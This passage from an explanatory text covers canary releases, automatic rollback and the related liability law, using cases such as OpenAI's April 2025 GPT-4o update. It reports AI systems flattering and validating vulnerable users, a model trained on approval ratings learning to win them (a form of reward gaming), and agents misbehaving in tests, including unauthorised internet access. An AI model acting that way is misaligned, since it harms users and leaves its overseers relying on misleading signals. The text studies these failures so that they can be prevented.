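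A longer canary makes most users wait longer for whatever the update improves. Suppose this update also repairs an older fault that harms one person a day. A 60-day canary at 1% would leave the old fault in place for nearly everyone and allow about 59 more harms, roughly twice the number it prevents. Widening the release in stages is a reasonable compromise. A day or two at 1% would catch the common faults, and three days at 20% would probably catch the rare one in the table.

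### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger or longer test does not help if the company measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

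OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and tried the best few on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The results of OpenAI's other tests of the model's behaviour also looked good.

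The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone were less happy with HH, which they thought felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In a lawsuit, such a discussion would come much closer to actual notice than a vague feeling about style.

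OpenAI released the change despite its testers' unease because the automated tests and A/B results were favourable. It later called this "the wrong call". The developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers (Willison, 2025, in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
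| Friday, April 25 | The rollout reaches all users, and complaints about flattery start at once |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI's release notes announce the reversal |

The problem was recognized within three days, which is fast compared with the other cases here. But the update had gone from a small test group to everyone in about a day, so hundreds of millions of people could have received its answers before then. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples of dangerous answers that users reported. In one, a person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly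 and powerfully."

OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic, but none of its release tests checked whether they were. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product, and flattery can improve all three. Testing HH on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked it.

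The training probably made this worse. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and it believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. An A/B test that counts the same thumbs-up ratings is a poor check on that training, because a model that has learned to win approval will also do well on the test.

The public probably recognised the problem faster because people posted whole answers online, where others could see how absurd they were, while a thumbs-up doesn't show what an answer said. When OpenAI had a suitable measure, it could act without waiting for an outcry. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because its monitoring had detected more content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

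The comparison group was flawed too. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. A comparison with GG could show whether HH was worse, but not whether GG was acceptable. Google recommends using absolute limits alongside comparisons because both groups can go wrong together. The rollback therefore removed the worst flattery but left millions of people with a milder form of it. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

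### Harms that take weeks to appear

The worst harm from sycophancy may develop slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. For some people, the effects lasted weeks or months. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

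If a harm takes a month of daily use to develop, a three-day canary will miss it even if every user is in the canary group. Under a rule in Google's handbook, a canary for software that processes long jobs, such as encoding a video, must last at least as long as one job. For someone who confides in a chatbot every night, the equivalent of one job may be several months of conversation.

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already done a longer study, for which they recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, the finding is a reason to be suspicious of a test in which more frequent use counts as a good result.

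Companies can't delay every update for months, but they could keep a small group on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. If signs of distress then rose among the majority, the company could check whether they had also risen in the small group. The comparison could show much sooner whether the update was responsible, though it would not prevent the harm.

Such comparisons need a lot of people. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, a canary group of 10,000 would include seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If an update raised the number by a fifth, the company would expect between eight and nine, which would be indistinguishable from chance variation. For the increase to equal three standard deviations, the group would need about 320,000 users. About 225 of them would show signs anyway, and about 45 more would because of the update. This assumes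 the company measures the signs equally well in both groups and knows the normal rate precisely.

### When canary users differ from everyone else

Even a large canary group won't reveal a fault if it includes none of the people the fault affects. Suppose the medicine service had released its faulty update first in Germany, where parents weigh their children in kilograms. Because the update misread only some weights in pounds, a year-long canary release there would not have revealed the fault, and the wrong doses would have begun on the day the update reached the United States.

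Companies often start with their own staff, who know the product well and may not use the same version as the public. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic said it would have more of its employees use the exact public version. Companies also often use volunteers, but people who sign up to try a new chatbot are probably more confident with technology than average and more likely to notice a mistake. Few of them will be children or people in a crisis.

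A random sample of users avoids most of these problems, and a company can adjust the sample if it expects an update to be riskier for some groups. It can include enough people from each group to compare the groups, or it can keep the riskiest uses out of the early stages and test them in simulation. Leaving them out protects people at first but gives the company less evidence when it later releases the change for those uses.

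### Testing on people who have not been told

A random sample of users usually includes people who don't know they are testing anything. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes A/B tests on "a small number of our users" but does not mention asking for their agreement. In its February 2026 release notes, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it periodically changes how long its models think by default, based on "ongoing experiments". In the same entry, it disclosed that one such change, on January 10, had accidentally lowered a setting it meant to leave alone, and that it took 25 days to restore that setting.

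The usual defence of canary releases is that every release is an experiment. Without a canary, the company would give the same untested change to everyone, also without asking. A 1% canary exposes a hundredth as many people to the same risk, so objecting to it seems to mean objecting to the safer option.

That argument is strong when the company has good reason to think a change is safe and would otherwise release it to everyone. It is much weaker when the company's own testers have doubts, because the company could instead fix the change or not release it. The argument also doesn't justify trying several versions of a chatbot to see which one brings people back most often, because the company gets most of the benefit while users bear the risk without knowing it.

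Medical researchers normally need consent from the people they experiment on, and critics can reasonably ask why a company testing emotional or medical advice should not need it too. But if only volunteers take part, the results may not apply to people who would have refused. Telling people what to look for also changes how they behave. This can spoil an A/B test of preferences, but it often helps in a search for harm, because someone who knows that a chatbot may have become too flattering is more likely to report it.

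As a compromise, the company could begin with informed volunteers and include a random sample of the public only if the volunteers find nothing serious. It could also tell all users that it tests changes this way and let them opt out. Opt-outs would make the sample slightly less representative, but using only volunteers would probably distort it much more.

Users also have an interest in being told when a test fails. Georgetown Law's list of unanswered questions includes how OpenAI told people, after the rollback, that they had received answers likely to validate their doubts or encourage impulsive acts. A canary makes such a warning easier because the company knows who had the new version. If the medicine service had given its update to 1% of parents, forty days of unread logs would have meant about four wrong doses instead of 400, and the company could have called each family. In court,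 it could argue that it had taken care to limit the danger. A family whose child was injured might answer that the company had foreseen a risk and tested the update on their child without asking.

### What companies say about staged release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to longer waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes to Claude Code that might make the model less capable.

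In 2026, both companies also released their most powerful models in stages, mainly to keep tools for finding software flaws away from attackers. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards (Engadget, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Days later, Anthropic took both offline to comply with a government order. On June 26, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

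On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said it would continue testing during this limited preview. It began releasing the model to paying ChatGPT users 13 days later.

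OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model to selected organisations first, in September, and paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers for longer, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

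These releases resemble canaries, but the companies deliberately chose first users they trusted. Security professionals can show a good deal about what skilled people can do with a model, but they are much less likely to show how it will talk to a lonely teenager, and a few days is too short to find out. To learn this, a company still needs to run an ordinary canary after the restricted stage, with a comparison group and measures of harm.

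*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees are debating whether to release the companies' strongest future models or keep them for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view because it happened during an internal test, so a canary release to customers would not have prevented it.

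A company can run simulations earlier than a canary, before even its own staff use the model. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. A second model imitated the files and tools, so the agents could not damage anything real. In most categories, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than the model it was to replace. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company later ran a similar simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

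## Automatic rollback and its limits

A canary release limits how many people a faulty change can reach, but it doesn't withdraw the change. In an automatic rollback, software does that, so the company doesn't lose hours or days waiting for a person to notice the problem and get permission to act.

### How the trigger works

An automatic rollback needs five things:

1. a measure, such as the share of requests that fail
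2. a limit for that measure
3. a rule for how long the measure must stay beyond the limit
4. an earlier version that the company knows to be good
5. a switch that restores that version without anyone's approval

One of the Microsoft monitors that Chen and colleagues describe has the first three. It raises a high-severity alert if more than 4% of a service's calls to other systems fail over 60 minutes. Automatic rollback would connect that alert to the switch instead of to an engineer. Google suggests a limit based on the gap between the canary group's error rate and everyone else's. If the gap is too wide, the software pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts a person.

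Rollback is fastest if the old version is still running. In a "blue/green" deployment, the company keeps two complete copies of its service and sends users to one of them, so going back only requires redirecting traffic. But this takes twice the computing resources, which is a serious expense for a large language model.

Restoring a service can take much longer than finding the fault. On January 14, 2026, a deployment reduced the capacity of Anthropic's servers and caused errors in two Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), the company began investigating at 08:34 UTC and had identified the issue by 08:45. It was rolling out a fix at 09:34, was working on another by 10:16, and declared the incident over at 14:17. Anthropic puts the disruption at about four hours. An automatic trigger would probably have saved a few minutes at most.

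### False alarms

Suppose software checks one measure every hour and rolls back a new version if the result is so bad that it would occur by chance only 5% of the time. A harmless version would then trigger about eight rollbacks a week (168 hours × 0.05 = 8.4).

The simplest remedy is to require several breaches in a row. If each check has a probability p of breaching the limit, independently of the others, the average number of checks before k breaches in a row is

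(1 − p^k) / (p^k × (1 − p))

The table compares false alarms (p = 0.05) with two real faults, a severe one that breaches the limit in every check and a milder one that breaches it in 60% of checks.

| Breaches needed in a row | Average time to a false alarm | Delay for the severe fault | Average delay for the milder fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 1 hour | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 17.5 days | 2 hours | 4.4 hours |
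| 3 | 351 days | 3 hours | 9.1 hours |

Requiring three breaches makes false alarms rare, but the milder fault then lasts more than five times as long as it would if one breach were enough. The sequential tests described earlier usually manage this trade-off better, because they also count results that fall just short of the limit.

In practice, checks are not independent, because a busy evening can push several in a row over the limit. This is another reason for a canary to have a comparison group. A measure that covers too long a period also causes false alarms. If a canary lasts 30 minutes but the software counts errors over the past hour, it may attribute errors from before the release to the new version. Google's rule is that the measure should cover no more time than the canary does.

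Waiting also avoids some pointless rollbacks. In 19.7% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, the service recovered by itself.

Netflix developed an internal system for judging canaries, then worked with Google on a public version called Kayenta. Google's *Introducing Kayenta* presents it as a replacement for slow, error-prone manual checks. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta compares the canary with the old version on each measure, using a statistical test that does not assume the data follow a bell curve. It marks each measure "Pass", "High" or "Low" and combines the results into a score, which in the simplest case is the percentage of measures that pass.

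Besides the pass mark of 95, Spinnaker's suggested starting settings include a three-hour canary, hourly checks and an "unhealthy" mark of 75. A score below the unhealthy mark ends the test early. With 12 equally weighted measures, four failures give a score of 67, so the release stops at the next check. One failure gives 92, so the test continues and collects more evidence, but the release fails if the score is still 92 at the end.

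When Kayenta is used to prevent harm, its data preparation needs care because it can hide problems. It can replace missing error counts with zeros, so an update that causes errors and also breaks the error reporting could look healthy. It can also discard outliers, which makes sense for one slow server but could remove a single extremely dangerous answer from the data.

### Harms that are hard to measure quickly

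Software can count crashes and failed requests within minutes. Google recommends relying on such clear signals in the first, smallest stage of a release and adding less certain measures later.

Automatic rollback can miss bad advice because the request still counts as successful. A lender can compare approval rates for men and women within a day if it has enough applicants, but a difference doesn't show which refusals were wrong. Psychological harm may appear long after a three-hour test. Automatic rollback probably would not have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the ratings OpenAI was watching had improved.

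A company can use a classifier instead of the measure it lacks, but the classifier's errors will then affect which updates it rolls back. Suppose one answer in 1,000 from a medical chatbot is dangerous. A classifier flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of safe ones, and the company rolls back any update that raises the number of flags by 20%.

| Version | Flags per 100,000 answers | Change | Result |
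|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,089 | – | – |
| Twice as many dangerous answers | 1,178 | +8% | Update stays |
| Equally safe, but a new style raises false flags to 1.3% | 1,389 | +28% | Rollback |
| Twice as many dangerous answers, worded so that the classifier catches only half | 1,098 | +1% | Update stays |

The system withdraws the harmless update and keeps both dangerous ones. A stricter 5% limit would catch the first dangerous update but not the second, and would withdraw even more harmless ones. Real classifiers make both kinds of error. In 3.8% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, the main symptom was a faulty content filter, which could let harmful material through or block valid requests.

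People could do better by reading samples. About 15% of the flags on the first dangerous update are correct, compared with 8% on the old version, so reading 300 flagged answers from each would probably reveal the difference. To catch the second dangerous update, they would also have to read answers that the classifier had not flagged. Reading takes too long for an automatic rollback, but the software could pause the release in the meantime. Pausing leaves most users on the version they already have, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would with a rollback.

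### What a rollback can undo

| What the company wants to reverse | What a rollback does |
|---|---|
| A prompt or setting | Restores the old one |
| A model on the company's own servers | Restores the old weights, if the company has kept them |
| Weights that other people have downloaded | Nothing; the company can only publish a corrected version and ask people to use it |
| An AI agent's completed action, such as a payment | Stops the new version from repeating it, but someone has to get the money back |
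| Advice that a user has already read | Nothing; the company has to warn the user |
| An injury | Nothing |

When one of Anthropic's models published a harmful software package during a test, 15 computer systems ran it. Restoring an earlier model would not have removed the package from any of them. A chatbot's earlier answers also stay in the conversation after a rollback.

A rollback also helps only if a change caused the problem. Engineers favour quick fixes such as rollbacks, but rollbacks ended only 15.2% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified. Hardware, network or storage problems caused 27.2% of the incidents, and a broken chip would usually affect the old software too.

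The old version may be worse in some other way. Suppose an update repairs a fault that harmed ten people a day and introduces one that harms four. A trigger that responds only to the new harm would restore the version that harms ten. Rolling back can also reopen a security hole that attackers now know about. The company needs to recheck the known good version from time to time, because it may no longer meet current standards.

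### The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025

Users may object to losing a version even if the company thinks its replacement is better. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no transition period, as Willison (2025) pointed out, and users' old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. This was an upgrade, but people who relied on GPT-4o lost it just as they would have in a rollback.

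TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that subscribers complained that GPT-4o had suited their work and way of communicating, and that some had come to see it as a companion. By August 8, Altman had agreed to bring it back for Plus subscribers. Within a week it was available by default to all paying users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

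The complaints were hard to interpret because some users may have been reacting to a technical fault and others to losing GPT-4o. In an update quoted by Willison, Altman explained that the software that chooses a model for each question had failed for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users' attachment to GPT-4o also didn't show that it was safe, since people can miss a chatbot that flatters them. But suddenly taking away a model that people depend on can also harm them, and a company that measures only the harm from keeping a model will overlook this.

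Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, but an automatic rollback happens without notice. A company could make an exception for emergencies and explain the reason for the rollback afterwards, but it would have to state that exception when making the promise.

### A limit as a commitment

When people set a limit before a release, they do not yet know whether the release will exceed it. Once the update is live, they have reasons to explain away a bad result. If OpenAI had automatically stopped any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, it would have stopped one weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Instead, staff had to judge each warning as it came. A limit fixed in advance commits developers to act on a measurement, but only if nobody can quietly raise the limit or turn off the automatic response.

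A written limit can also become evidence, because it shows that the company foresaw a kind of harm and considered a certain amount of it serious enough to act on. If managers override the rollback and someone is then hurt, the claimant can argue that the company fell short of its own idea of reasonable care. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what care requires, not as the legal standard itself.

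A high limit can cause a company just as much trouble. The medicine service described earlier gave ten wrong doses in every 10,000 answers, or 0.1%. If its limit had been 0.5%, the rollback would not have happened, and a family could show the jury that the company had planned to tolerate up to 50 wrong doses a day. A company that avoids creating such evidence by not writing down a limit still takes a risk, because a claimant could argue that a careful company would have had one.

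### Later repairs as evidence under Rule 407

A company might also fear that a rollback will look like an admission of fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives it some protection. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a claimant cannot use evidence of that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The court may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness. It may also admit it to prove who controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. Most states have a similar rule.

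*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) gives the drafters' two reasons for the rule. A repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, because a careful company also learns from accidents. People might also put off repairs that a jury could hold against them. According to *Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007), Wisconsin's highest court doubted the second reason. It found no evidence that people know about the rule or change their behaviour because of it, and a company that leaves a danger in place risks many more lawsuits.

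Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, as a committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) confirms. Suppose the medicine company restores its old version on day 40. A family whose child was injured on day 38 cannot use the rollback to prove negligence. But if a parent wrote down a wrong dose on day 30 and gave it on day 45, the rollback came before the injury, so the rule does not exclude it. That family could use the rollback to ask why the company had not also warned them.

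An automatic rollback also separates the decision from the action, since the company sets the limit weeks before the software acts on it. In *Kaczmarek v. Allied Chemical* (1987), a hose came loose and sprayed a truck driver with sulphuric acid. Allied had decided before the accident to replace the hose couplings, but replaced them only afterwards. Boyko and Vacca report that the court excluded evidence of the replacement but treated the earlier decision as admissible. By the same reasoning, a jury could hear about the limit a company had set, even if it could not hear about the rollback.

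Courts disagree about whether a later safety measure must respond to the claimant's injury to be excluded as evidence. An automatic rollback responds to a change in a metric, and the company may not know that anyone has been hurt. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), a federal appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a medical cooling device and held that the maker's reasons for the change were irrelevant. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, a federal court in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. If a rise in software crashes triggered a rollback that also happened to end some dangerous medical advice, the first court would probably exclude evidence of the rollback, while the second might admit it.

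McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach, because without it a company could exclude almost any later improvement. Boyko and Vacca prefer to follow the rule's text, which does not mention motive. Their reading suits automatic rollback better, since under the Ohio approach the rule would protect a company that waited for an injury but not one whose software acted first.

**Remote updates.** The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida has applied the rule to a recall that Tesla carried out by software update. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance system hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In December 2023 the company issued a recall that made the system alert drivers more often, among other changes. The court's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, issued shortly before a trial set for July 2025, allowed evidence of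 the recall to show that the change was feasible. The claimants could not use other later changes to Autopilot to prove fault. They could still seek punitive damages with evidence that Tesla knew of a defect and failed to act, as long as any earlier crashes they relied on were similar enough.

The court added that feasibility was largely moot, because Tesla did not dispute that it could have made the change. A company that rolls back will find feasibility even harder to dispute, because it had already been using the safer version.

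**Other companies' measures.** Most courts admit evidence of a repair made by someone other than the defendant, according to Boyko and Vacca. If a provider rolls back its model and an injured patient sues only the hospital that used the model, the patient can probably tell the jury about the rollback.

**Logs.** Rule 407 excludes evidence of the measures themselves, but not every record connected with them. Suppose the medicine service's software restores the old version after three breaches in a row. It records breaches at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, then rolls back at 11:00. A dose given at 10:30 injures a child. The rule does not prevent the family from using the first two readings to show notice, because they came before the injury. Those readings are also better evidence than the rollback of what the company knew in time, because the rollback shows only that the software had recorded three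 breaches by 11:00.

Courts are less certain to admit an analysis that the company writes afterwards. Boyko and Vacca found that a slim majority of jurisdictions admit such investigations, reasoning that a report by itself prevents nothing. But Massachusetts excludes the results of a defendant's investigation into the causes of an accident.

As with a classifier's flags, it is unsettled whether the company knew what its software had recorded if no employee saw the readings. The family has a good argument that it did, because the company had authorised the software to act on those readings without asking anyone. The company could reply that it had authorised action only on the third breach, since acting on a single breach would have meant a false alarm every 20 hours. The jury would then have to decide whether waiting for the third breach was reasonable when the software was setting doses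 for children.
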